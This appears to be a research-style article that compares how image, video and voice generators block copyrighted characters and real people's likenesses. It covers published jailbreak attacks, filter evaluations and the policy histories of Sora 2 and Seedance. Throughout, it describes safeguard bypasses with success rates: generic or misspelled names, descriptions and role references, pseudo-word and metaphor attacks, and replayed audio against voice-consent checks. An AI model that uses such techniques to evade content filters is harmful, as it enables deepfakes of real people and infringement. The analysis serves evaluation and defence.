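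Single words can have the same effect. He and colleagues looked for words that often appear beside a character's name in LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures that developers use to train generators. Five such words worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and twenty worked better. Words picked from collections of plain text were mostly less effective, as we would expect if the generator learned the link between words and characters from captions.

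Two generic words, "videogame" and "plumber", were enough to generate Mario. A sensible blocklist would include neither word, and a user could type both without thinking of Nintendo.

### Characters without their names

The 50 characters came from 18 studios and subsidiaries. He et al. tested five image generators and one video generator, but did most of the analysis on Playground v2.5, an open image model. They used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to classify whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. Its labels matched the majority human judgment on 82.5% of 200 pictures.

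A second score measured whether the user still got roughly what they wanted, such as a cartoon mouse in place of Mickey Mouse.

Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt contained the name and about 24 when it contained only a 60-word description. Leaving out the name therefore protected only about a fifth of the characters the model could draw. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters, but some descriptions got through and produced close copies. He et al. show examples of this but give no success rate.

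They also tested two defences on Playground. The first was to rewrite prompts using GPT-4 and a version of DALL·E 3's own instructions. The second was to add a negative prompt, a list of words to steer the picture away from. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that still appeared.

| Prompt that reached the generator | No negative prompt | Name in the negative prompt | Name and associated words in the negative prompt |
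|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14.3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

When prompt rewriting was the only safeguard, almost half of the characters still appeared. Rewriting can fail because it replaces a name with a description, which is also how users get around a blocklist. The rewritten prompt for Mario dropped his name but kept the moustache, the red cap and the blue overalls. Failed rewrites also contained somewhat more of the words most strongly associated with the character than successful ones did.

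With both defences in place, the four open image models each still generated between two and five characters, and the video model generated eleven. The pictures matched the user's broad request about as well as before. But a negative prompt with the character's name works only if the system has already identified the character the user wants.

He and colleagues didn't test rewriting on real people, where it may work better. The rewriter's substitute for LeBron James, "a professional basketball player", fits thousands of people, so it doesn't identify him the way a description of Mario's clothes identifies Mario.

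The rewriting instructions also treat characters and real people differently. Researchers extracted the instructions from GPT-4, so they may not match OpenAI's exact text. The rewriter should change a character's defining feature, such as colour or hairstyle. If the prompt names a real person, the rewriter should alter it even if the name is misspelled or unfamiliar, and should replace a revealing title such as "president" with "politician". Whoever wrote these rules evidently expected users to misspell people's names and to refer to people by their office.

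### Misspelled names

A misspelling can affect the generator as well as the blocklist. When He and colleagues changed one random letter in each character's name, Playground drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three letters changed it drew only one. Playground had no blocklist in this test, so the other characters did not appear because the model no longer recognised their names.

Something similar happens with real faces. For *NAMESAKES* (2026), Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people from Wikipedia, ranging from film stars to people few readers would know. They paired each name with a similar-looking invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Four open image models then drew four pictures for every name.

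If a model has learned what a person looks like, its four pictures should show much the same face. If it hasn't, it makes up a plausible face each time, and the four differ more. Let $e_i$ be the list of numbers that a face-recognition network produces for picture $i$, and $\bar{e}$ the average of the $k$ lists. The spread is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}\rVert^2$$

Alper and colleagues combined this spread with a measure of how closely the faces resembled those the model generated for other names. For SDXL-Base, one of the four models, they used the two measures to distinguish real names from altered ones correctly 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half. That would be impossible if the altered names reliably produced the same faces as the real ones.

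The comparison with the test on characters is imperfect because Alper and colleagues changed both the first name and the surname. A lighter misspelling might preserve more of the likeness.

For the least famous tenth of people, the measures barely distinguished real names from altered ones, presumably because the models had never learned those faces. Adding such a person to a blocklist would do little to protect them, since typing their name doesn't produce their face. The models also differed. SDXL-Base and a faster version of it drew recognisable pictures of the actor Casey Wilson, while two Flux models drew generic faces.

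Commercial systems may be better than these open models at generating the intended subject from an altered name. 404 Media tested Sora 2 in October 2025, after OpenAI had tightened its rules on characters. Sora refused to make a clip of the game Animal Crossing when the request gave the title, but it accurately recreated one game in the series when the reporter reordered and misspelled the title.

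An altered name also worked for a real person, though less well. Sora refused a request that named Hasan Piker, a political streamer, but accepted one with his name rearranged. The man in the clip had the same glasses as Piker and similar hair, facial hair and voice, but didn't look exactly like him. For the cartoon *American Dad*, a description of the characters was enough, without an altered name, to produce a clip that looked and sounded like the programme.

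The altered requests for the game and the streamer also included context, such as what the video should show. 404 Media didn't test the context alone, so it is unclear how much the altered names helped. They probably did in Piker's case, since many streamers talk about politics. 404 Media also didn't report how many attempts failed. But its article shows that the same trick got past Sora's checks for both a studio's property and a real person.

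An image generator can produce a real person's likeness even when the prompt alters their name. In 2024, a fake nude picture of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media found that users had made it with Microsoft's image generator, Designer, by misspelling her name or using her nicknames. They had also described sexual acts without explicit terms, so the substitutions got past the checks on both the name and the act.

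### The same attacks on characters and politicians

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested five published attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 prompts from each category of their benchmark of risky prompts. The model had the same filters as before, including the keyword list of names.

Two of the attacks, MMA and SneakyPrompt, use pseudo-words, which mean nothing to a reader but still lead the generator to the forbidden subject. MMA looks for strings whose numerical representation is close to that of the original prompt. The other three attacks use language models to reword the request. DACA breaks the subject into visual parts, PGJ substitutes things that look similar, and MJA uses metaphor.

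The published table's column labels appear to be out of order, so its figures for characters are probably wrong. As printed, metaphor got past the keyword list and produced the subject for 70% of the character prompts and 8% of the politician prompts, while MMA's pseudo-words did so for 82% and 60%.

The table also lists success rates for prompts without any attack. With the filter for unsafe text in place, these are 66% for theft and 16% for logos. In the benchmark's main test, the same filter let through 9% for theft and 63% for logos. Random sampling of 50 prompts per category is very unlikely to explain this reversal.

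The paper's chart of the same attacks lists the categories in a different order. If the table's columns follow the chart's order, the percentages become 6% for theft and 66% for logos, close to the main test's results. The results for the other filters also fit this order better. Political figures are in the same position in both orders, so their scores don't change. The table below gives both readings for characters.

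| Attack on the keyword list | Characters, labels as published | Characters, order of the chart | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pseudo-words (MMA) | 82% | 58% | 60% |
| Pseudo-words (SneakyPrompt) | 10% | 34% | 20% |
| Visual parts (DACA) | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| Similar-looking things (PGJ) | 34% | 18% | 10% |
| Metaphor (MJA) | 70% | 34% | 8% |

If the labels follow the chart's order, MMA's pseudo-words defeat the list equally often for both categories, a clear case of a shared weakness. Metaphor succeeds for 17 of the 50 character prompts but only 4 of the 50 politician prompts, a gap unlikely to be chance. The other two rewording attacks also succeed more often on characters, whichever labels are right.

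Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws politicians readily when no filter stops it, so metaphor must have failed for another reason. Some rewordings may not have identified the person clearly enough, leading the model to draw somebody else. The filter may have blocked others, since its keywords for politicians include "political leader" as well as names. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed in each way.

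Pseudo-words can also fail, because a classifier that works from a text encoder's numbers can still detect a forbidden prompt after someone has disguised its letters. With the unsafe-text filter on, MMA raised the success rate for politicians only from 16% to 20%. But SneakyPrompt raised it to 54%, so this kind of filter doesn't stop every pseudo-word. For characters, going by the chart's order, 66% of prompts got past the filter without any attack, so there was little need to disguise them.

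Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks against all four filters at once. The best attack succeeded for 10% of the politician prompts. For characters, the best rate was 40% using the chart's order and 32% using the published order.

### Does a description identify anybody?

Some arithmetic helps to explain why descriptions work so poorly for faces. Suppose that each trait in a description fits one person in four and that the traits are independent. Of the world's 8 billion people, the number who fit a description with five such traits is

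$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^5} \approx 7.8 \text{ million}$$

Real traits aren't independent, and some are much rarer than one in four, but an ordinary description still matches many people. This fits the results of Hoag and colleagues, whose indirect prompts rarely produced a recognisable celebrity.

A prompt can still identify a person without describing their face. A role that only one person holds can do this far better than hair colour and a jawline. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Sora 2 blocked prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. When the testers referred to him by his role instead, on October 10, 2025, Sora produced videos of a man in a military-style outfit who resembled him.

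The same prompt failed on several accounts when tried again on October 15 and 16. Sora also blocked prompts that referred to Donald Trump and Elon Musk by their careers. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or the earlier prompt may have worked by chance. Either way, some part of the system could apparently connect a description of a career with a person. That would be harder with a private person, but the generator couldn't identify a private person by job title either.

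A real face can appear even when the prompt doesn't refer to a person. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found that ordinary shop wording for a T-shirt could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a picture of someone wearing one, and in one case the source gave the person's name. The model had linked the wording to a particular product picture. A user might well assume the face was invented, and a safeguard that checks only the prompt would find no reference to a person.

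This kind of memorisation happens by chance, though, so it gives users no practical way to request a particular person, whereas they can request Mario with generic words.

### Catching the description

A prompt classifier can catch many descriptions of characters. A study by He and colleagues tested two versions on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. The first asked a language model whether the text resembled a copyrighted character, and it flagged 94% of the descriptions and 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. The second compared the text with a database of character descriptions and did slightly worse, flagging 91% and 4.4%.

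When few users want a protected character, even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests describe a protected character. At the language model's rates, the system would correctly flag 94 of them but also flag about 330 requests that don't, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. An operator could reduce the harm by using the flag to add a negative prompt instead of refusing the request. When He and colleagues added the correct character's name as a negative prompt, the number of characters that appeared from 60-word descriptions fell from 21 to about 10.

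The ordinary prompts in that test were also easy to tell apart from descriptions of characters. *InGuard* (2026) includes harder cases. Its policy protects five characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants, and a guard model should flag prompts that name them. But some test prompts describe lookalikes, which share visual features with a protected character without being that character, and blocking one of these prompts counts as a mistake. So a description that He and colleagues' detector is meant to catch could be a harmless request under *InGuard*'s policy.

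For real people, the same approach could probably catch references to a unique office or a well-known career, since a language model may be able to identify the person from them. Nobody appears to have measured this. If a prompt describes only a face, the operator would have to rely on an output classifier instead, because refusing every prompt that might fit some famous actor would block a large share of ordinary portraits.

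### Scores for video generators

Two papers report attack success rates for commercial video generators, with public figures and copyright as separate categories. Their attacks are more elaborate than swapping a name, so the rates measure how well each system resists attack in general. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used text alone, with 50 prompts per category. *The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined text with images and used 20 prompts per category on the commercial systems.

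In Peng and colleagues' tests, Google's Veo 3.1 produced forbidden content in 24% of attempts on public figures and 30% of those on copyrighted material. The rates were 36% and 18% for Seedance, and 16% and 14% for Sora 2. Li and colleagues, who used different inputs and a different judge, found higher rates for Sora 2, at 45% for public figures and 70% for copyrighted material. The rates were 70% and 75% for MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3, and 65% and 90% for xAI's Grok Imagine.

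The two sets of Sora figures aren't comparable, and neither paper shows that one category is consistently better protected. Copyright scored higher on all three systems Li and colleagues tested, but with 20 prompts per category, the five-point gap on Hailuo is a single video. Peng and colleagues found a higher rate for copyright on Veo but a much higher rate for public figures on Seedance.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, both categories scored far below the average for all 14 kinds of content, which was between 60% and 70% on these three systems. They suspect this is partly because an attack must both get past the filters and produce a recognisable face or protected symbol. For example, a deepfake of a president has to look like him, whereas a violent clip can show anyone. Scores for public figures could therefore rise as video generators improve, even if the filters stay the same.

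## What happened to likeness when Sora and Seedance blocked characters?

OpenAI blocked characters in Sora 2 in October 2025, but real people don't seem to have gained any protection until the company worked on likeness separately. ByteDance promised, and later released, both kinds of safeguard together for Seedance 2.0, so it is much harder to tell whether one helped the other.

We can treat both products as natural experiments, in which a company changes something for its own reasons and outsiders compare what happened before and after. The experiments are rough because nobody appears to have sent the same prompts to either product before and after each change. Most of the evidence instead comes from company statements, clips posted by users and a few attempts by journalists.

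### Sora 2's first rules

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, users could generate a studio's characters unless the studio objected, but could generate a living person only if that person had agreed. OpenAI said it took measures to block videos of public figures who hadn't agreed. People who had agreed could see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. OpenAI later renamed this consent feature "characters", so a "character" in its posts is often a real person.

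The owners of fictional characters had less control. OpenAI told studios about its policy only a few days before the launch, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. A studio couldn't withdraw its whole catalogue at once and had to make individual requests. Disney told OpenAI in a letter to exclude all of Disney's material, and argued that it didn't have to opt out to keep its rights.

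Within a day, users were posting clips of SpongeBob SquarePants as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. By Friday, October 3, OpenAI had begun to block more characters. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders a system "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". OpenAI was therefore extending a rule for people to characters, whereas people usually ask whether protections for characters extend to people. Altman was describing who gives permission, and the filters behind the two rules may have had nothing in common.

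The table shows how the rules changed during that first month.

| Subject | At launch, September 30 | After October 3 | By late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected characters | Allowed unless the owner objected | Many more blocked, with more control promised to owners | Same rule |
| Living people | Only with their consent | Same rule | Same rule, with better filters promised |
| Dead public figures | Allowed | Same rule | Allowed unless their representatives objected |

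On Friday, October 3, OpenAI changed its rule for characters but not the other two rules. If blocking characters also protected people, unauthorised clips of real people should have become rarer after that date.

### A block that leaked and overreached

The new block on characters missed some at first. TheWrap's reporter soon generated a video with Godzilla dancing in the background, and another showing a flight through something like the Death Star's trench with *Star Wars* fighters in pursuit. Warner Bros. Discovery told OpenAI that characters from *Rick and Morty* were getting through. On October 6, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, called for "immediate and decisive action". Altman had already warned that some characters would get past the filters and that fixing this would take several attempts.

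The block was also too broad. By October 8, Sora was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. When the reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app warned of possible "similarity to third-party content". Users complained that they could hardly generate anything.

Some of these refusals are easier to defend than others. US copyright has expired on the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* and the first Winnie-the-Pooh book, but not on many of Disney's later versions. If a user just asks for Pooh, the model will probably draw the Disney version, since its training data likely contained far more pictures of it. Dracula comes from an 1897 novel that nobody owns, so a general request for him should have been fine, even though studios can own a particular film's version.

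The over-blocking is a small example of coverage transfer, because a safeguard meant for studios' characters also blocked characters that no studio owned. Given how many users complained, it may also have blocked some harmless requests for people. But 404 Media's examples are all fictional characters, and the app's message refers to third-party content, not likeness.

There is little evidence about living people from the following days. On October 10, a week after the change, NewsGuard's testers got a lookalike of President Zelensky by referring to his role. 404 Media's reporter got an imperfect copy of the streamer Hasan Piker using an altered name. Likeness protection therefore still had gaps after OpenAI tightened its rules on characters. The gaps may have been larger in September, but nobody appears to have run the same requests then.

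Dead celebrities offer a better comparison. At launch, OpenAI allowed both them and characters by default, then changed the default for characters only. Users posted videos protesting the new blocks, including one in which Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to the blocks. A user must have made that video after OpenAI announced the change, so Sora was still generating King around the time it was blocking Dracula. Bob Ross, the television painter who died in 1995, also appeared in clips, some with offensive remarks.

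The character filter may have been able to recognise King, and OpenAI may have set it to allow him because the rules permitted dead public figures. So the comparison is weak evidence of what the filter could detect, but it does show that a company can block characters very broadly without protecting a famous real person at all.

### Bryan Cranston's complaint

Living actors got a separate fix later in October. The actor Bryan Cranston objected that users had generated his likeness without his consent. In a joint statement with OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, he later thanked the company for improving its guardrails, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*. OpenAI promised to make it harder to recreate people who had not consented, but didn't explain how.

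Tom's Guide writes that Sora 2 originally allowed celebrities' likenesses unless they opted out, and that Altman later reversed this. It probably confused the rule for likeness with the rule for characters. OpenAI's launch post describes consent for likeness, and Altman was already referring to an "opt-in model for likeness" on October 3, before Cranston's statement. If consent was the rule all along, the filters meant to enforce it failed in Cranston's case, and OpenAI had to repair them rather than write a new rule.

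If actors were safer by November, the work on likeness is the obvious explanation. We can't rule out that the character filters also helped, because OpenAI was probably still adjusting them in the same weeks. It's also unclear when users made the clips of Cranston. Any clips made after October 3 would show that an actor remained exposed while Sora was blocking Winnie the Pooh, but earlier ones wouldn't be evidence about the effect of blocking characters.

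Restricting videos of one dead person did not protect others either. OpenAI apologised to King's family and restricted videos of him, but Tom's Guide reported that clips of John F. Kennedy and Stephen Hawking were still circulating. Under the new policy, OpenAI would block videos of a dead person only after that person's representatives came forward. The company didn't have to extend the restriction on King to anyone else, even though a name list could quickly have covered all three men.

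Other video generators had apparently avoided much of this trouble. According to Tom's Guide, Google had designed Veo 3 to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures, and OpenAI's own first version of Sora hadn't caused the same problem. So Sora 2's trouble with dead celebrities came at least partly from OpenAI's decision to allow them, and excluding them would not have required better filtering technology.

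### Photographs of friends, and the closure

OpenAI loosened its likeness rules in March 2026 by letting users animate photographs of family and friends. In a March 23 post, OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made through the consent feature, and even stricter limits when a photograph included children or people who looked young. These videos all carried a watermark when shared.

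These limits were clearly likeness safeguards, separate from the character filters. A photograph of somebody's brother contains nothing that belongs to a studio, so a character filter would have nothing to detect. It is less clear how well the limits worked, because users only had to attest that everyone in a photograph had agreed. Protection against users who lied depended on the stricter filters, which OpenAI didn't describe in detail.

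There was little time to find out, because Sora became unavailable on April 26, less than five weeks after the post about photographs. OpenAI had announced the closure within days of the post, after downloads had fallen 45% by January and its licensing deal with Disney had collapsed, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026).

### Seedance 2.0 provokes two kinds of complaint

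ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026, and users almost immediately posted clips of both actors and studio characters. The most famous clip, which shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, drew 1.7 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

The studios' letters concentrated on copyright. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying "a pirated library" of its characters. Paramount sent a letter the next day in response to the clip of Cruise and Pitt, but it alleged "blatant infringement" of its intellectual property, according to TechSpot. The MPA followed on February 20 with its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement" of its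 members' property. By the end of March, six major studios had sent their own letters.

SAG-AFTRA complained instead that Seedance 2.0 disregarded "basic principles of consent". An actor could make that complaint about the rooftop fight even if no studio owned anything in it. ByteDance could have addressed the studios' complaint with a better character filter, but not the union's.

In its public reply, ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards to prevent unauthorised use of "intellectual property and likeness by users", according to Screen Daily. Reuters' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool* (2026) dates the pledge to February 16. On the same day, Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) described the company as rushing to block both iconic characters and celebrity deepfakes.

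Futurism's *Monkey Seedance* reports that ByteDance claimed to have already stopped users from generating clips of real people. If so, ByteDance acted on likeness before it introduced the character block it announced in the spring, the reverse of the order at OpenAI. Any drop in clips of actors during February would be due to a likeness fix. But Futurism doubted how well the measure would work, given OpenAI's difficulties with Sora.

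### The spring relaunch

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. It shelved the plan while its lawyers dealt with the complaints, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which cites The Information. The international release began in late March through CapCut, ByteDance's video editor. OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) recorded it on March 26.

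CapCut's version blocked users from making videos from any image or clip that contained a real face, and from generating copyrighted characters without authorisation. Both blocks were new, and ByteDance had strengthened them with help from an outside red team (testers who try to break a system's safeguards). Because they arrived together, a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects on likeness. How much we can work out depends on how the person gets into the video.

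Seedance's rule against real faces should stop a user from making a video from a snapshot of a neighbour. The character block wouldn't, because nothing in the snapshot belongs to a studio. The rule is the clearest gain for likeness in Seedance's history, and unlike most of Sora's fixes it covers private people as well as stars, though it also stops users from uploading their own faces. ByteDance was refusing all photographs with faces in the same week that OpenAI was inviting users to animate photographs of their friends. Both companies were blocking characters at the time, so a policy on characters evidently doesn't determine the policy on likeness.

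If a user types Tom Cruise's name and uploads nothing, the rule against real faces in uploads doesn't apply. ByteDance's February measure might stop the request, if it was still in force. A character filter might also stop it if the prompt mentions one of Cruise's films. In this case we can't tell which safeguard, if any, stopped the request.

A request for Cranston as Walter White, his character in *Breaking Bad*, would be just as ambiguous, because a filter for that character could block it. A request for Cranston buying groceries would test likeness protection much better.

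Even a large fall in the number of celebrity clips would be hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that CapCut at first offered Seedance 2.0 only to paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. The United States was not on the list. Fewer clips of Hollywood actors might mean only that fewer of their fans had access.

Comparing the services that offer the model could help separate these effects. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the blocks on uploaded faces and characters as features of CapCut, but ByteDance also offered the model through its own developer services and through other companies, such as Higgsfield.ai. A researcher could send the same requests through CapCut and a developer service, but would need to know which filters each service used, since a service might have its own.

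The Next Web mentions reports that inventive prompts could still get the relaunched version to produce "likeness-adjacent" results, which evoke a real person or a copyrighted figure without quite reproducing them. This suggests that both safeguards share a weakness, but the article gives no success rates and doesn't identify the testers. In Peng and colleagues' tests, attacks on Seedance succeeded twice as often for public figures as for copyrighted material, which doesn't fit well with the idea that its protection for characters extends to people.

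### Version 2.5 and the agreement with the studios

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31, 2026. Users could now supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for a single video, and the model could generate 30 seconds at a time instead of 15, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Allowing so many uploads makes the rule on them more important, because any of the 40 images and video clips could contain somebody's face, and even a checker that rarely misses a face would have many more chances to miss one.

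In August, Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* reported that research had found the new version, Seedance 2.5, was successfully blocking attempts to steal Hollywood's intellectual property, according to a short summary on the news site WorldPing. The summary doesn't say who did the research, how many prompts they used or whether they asked for any actors.

Deadline's headline says that Seedance 2.5 blocks "Hollywood rip-offs" and mentions Cruise and Pitt only as a reminder of February's chaos. PlayGround.ru's headline, *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, says that the model has begun to block deepfakes of the two actors, but the site's own summary of the research also refers to intellectual property. PlayGround.ru may have mistaken the reminder for a research result. Its headline is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested actors, and the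 research is better evidence for ByteDance's character filter than for its likeness filter.

ByteDance first released Seedance 2.5 on Jimeng AI and Doubao Pro, and had not yet opened it to developers. If its filters differ between apps, as the description of version 2.0 suggests, a good test result on one app may not hold on another.

On August 17, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on how AI models in ByteDance's apps TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina may use existing film and television properties, according to *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026). The two sides did not release the details. *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (Chen, 2026) also presents the agreement as protection for Hollywood's properties.

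The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said the association had been working with ByteDance for several months on guardrails for Seedance and for Seedream, its image generator. The MPA says ByteDance took its feedback and added new guardrails, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). So the improvement that Deadline reported could well have come from months of work on studios' complaints. That would make it a fix specifically for characters, much as the changes after Cranston's complaint were specifically for likeness.

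The agreement may still help actors in some cases. A filter that blocks a recreated scene from a Tom Cruise film also blocks the fake Cruise in it. But Rivkin's statement describes copyright as the cornerstone of the industry, and the studios don't own Cruise's face. Unless the undisclosed terms cover likeness, the agreement gives ByteDance no new reason to block him in an invented scene unrelated to any film. ByteDance's February pledge did cover likeness, but the company made it to the public, and there is no sign that performers have an agreement like the studios'.

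### Meta's Muse

In July 2026, a dispute over Muse, Meta's new image generator, centered on people's likenesses. After criticism of Muse grew, the talent agency CAA, which represents actors and other performers, called on Meta to protect likenesses better. CAA said nobody should use a person's "name, image, likeness, voice or creative work" without "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*).

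CAA's statement is a demand, so it isn't evidence of whether any filter in Muse protects people. But it differs usefully from the studios' letters to ByteDance. Paramount treated a fake fight between two actors as an infringement of its property, while CAA started from the person and asked for one rule covering both a performer's face and work, which a company couldn't satisfy with a character filter. The word "documented" also makes CAA's demand stricter than Sora's rule for photographs, which only required users to declare that their friends had agreed.

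## Do the safeguards reach voices?

Image classifiers check video frames and transcript filters check the words spoken, so neither can recognise a voice by its sound. Suppose a user makes a clip of a cartoon fox reading a cake recipe in a well-known actor's voice. The frames show no real face and the transcript contains only the recipe, so nothing in either would trigger a block.

For Sora 2, OpenAI screened prompts, several frames of each video and transcripts of the generated speech. It also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists, and its consent feature covered a person's voice as well as their face. But OpenAI didn't describe any check that compared a generated voice with a real one. If Sora had one, it didn't block 404 Media's clip of a man who looked and sounded similar to Hasan Piker.

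Transcripts are still worth checking because a filter can catch a scam script in any voice. But the filter can't protect the voice's owner when the words are harmless.

### How a system recognises a speaker

In speaker verification, a neural network turns recordings into lists of numbers and the system compares them, much as face matching does with photographs. A company that already matches faces could use the same method for voices, but it would need recordings of everyone it wants to protect and a different network, trained on speech.

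Here too, the threshold trades missed matches against false ones. Suppose a service checks 50,000 clips, 200 of which imitate somebody on its list. The error rates in this table are assumed:

| Threshold | Imitations missed | Other clips wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30%, or 60 clips | 0.1%, or 50 clips |
| Loose | 5%, or 10 clips | 2%, or 996 clips |

The looser threshold stops 50 more imitations but blocks almost 950 more harmless clips.

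*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) measured this trade-off on professional voice actors in Japan, whose published samples include narration, dialogue and character voices. Kato cloned 120 actors with Seed-VC, a voice-conversion system, then compared the clones with stored voices of about 1,100 actors, including the 120. The table gives results for a general speaker model trained on English and for one trained on Japanese voice actors. The table's balanced threshold makes missed and false matches equally common for real recordings, and its strict threshold limits false matches to about 1%.

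| Speaker model | Threshold | Clones that matched the right actor | Clones attributed to a different actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | Balanced | 68% | 19% |
| General English | Strict | 14% | 0.3% |
| Japanese voice actors | Balanced | 82% | 1.5% |
| Japanese voice actors | Strict | 57% | 0% |

No threshold worked well for the general model. The specialised model did much better, but it still missed 18% of the clones at the balanced threshold. A company that buys a standard speaker model and uses it on film dubbing may therefore get a far higher error rate than the published one.

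Kato also cloned freelance actors who weren't on the list. At the balanced threshold, the general model wrongly matched 54% of their Seed-VC clones to actors on the list, and the specialised model 14%. The freelancers' real recordings produced false matches at similar rates, 49% and 17.5%, so cloning wasn't the main cause. Trained voices are hard to tell apart, partly because each actor performs in so many styles.

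Human listeners are not a reliable standard either. In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other a clone of the same person, 41% of responses were "different". For two real recordings of one person, made on different occasions, 31% were also "different", so the 41% alone doesn't show that the clones were poor. In most trials the listener didn't identify the public figure by name, and fans would probably do better.

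Tang and Groh then compared eleven speech models with the listeners. The best model explained 61% of the variation in listeners' judgments that any model could have explained. One model with a 12% error rate at identifying speakers agreed with the listeners as well as models with error rates below 2%. A voice filter with a very low error rate may therefore block clones that few people would recognise and miss others that sound convincing to listeners.

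### Asking the speaker

Consent checks avoid much of this difficulty because the system has to compare a new recording with only one voice, but many products lack even these checks. In March 2025, the US non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers easily cloned an employee's voice from publicly available audio with four of them, as Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. These four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

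The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the user to speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports got past Resemble AI's requirement for live speech by playing a recording. Only Descript's spoken consent statement was somewhat effective. One employee's voice is a small sample, but even one success shows that a product doesn't verify consent.

Speechify later gave users a script to read aloud. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, the product didn't check whether the recording matched the script. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They also had a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The product apparently had no effective check on what a cloned voice could say either. The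 complaint is an advocacy document and doesn't report how many attempts failed.

*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check for a Turkish speech system. Before the system trains a close copy of a voice, the speaker must read a random sentence within 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks the words, which blocks most old recordings, and a speaker model compares the voice with the uploaded samples. At the chosen threshold, the check rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different speakers.

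The first figure, 0.5%, is uncertain because the test had only 84 pairs of recordings from the same speaker. A single rejection would make the rate 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be some kind of estimate between possible counts, and the true rate could easily be a few percent. The figure for different speakers comes from 2,460 pairs of recordings, but only 13 people.

Even with a better speaker model, the check could also be passed by a good clone, made elsewhere, reading the random sentence. Saygili and colleagues stop their own service from synthesising a pending sentence, but they can't control other services, so a company's consent check depends partly on how careful its competitors are. NBC Miami mentions the same weakness in Descript's check.

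The Turkish system also offers quicker clones from a short recording, and for these it requires only the user's statement that the speaker agreed. OpenAI is stricter with voices made from recordings, requiring a separate recording of the speaker giving consent and limiting the feature to eligible customers.

### Forbidden voices and approved voices

A consent check doesn't help a service that receives a finished clip and has to work out whose voice it contains. One option is a list of forbidden voices. ElevenLabs's No-Go Voices safeguard blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. The successful clone of the Consumer Reports employee's voice shows how little such a list helps a private person. It doesn't show whether the list works for the people on it, since the employee presumably wasn't one of them.

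Speaker models that suit a consent check may be too inaccurate for a list. Suppose a service used the Turkish system's threshold to compare each new voice with 300 forbidden ones, and the errors were independent. The chance of at least one false match would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0045)^{300} \approx 74\%$$

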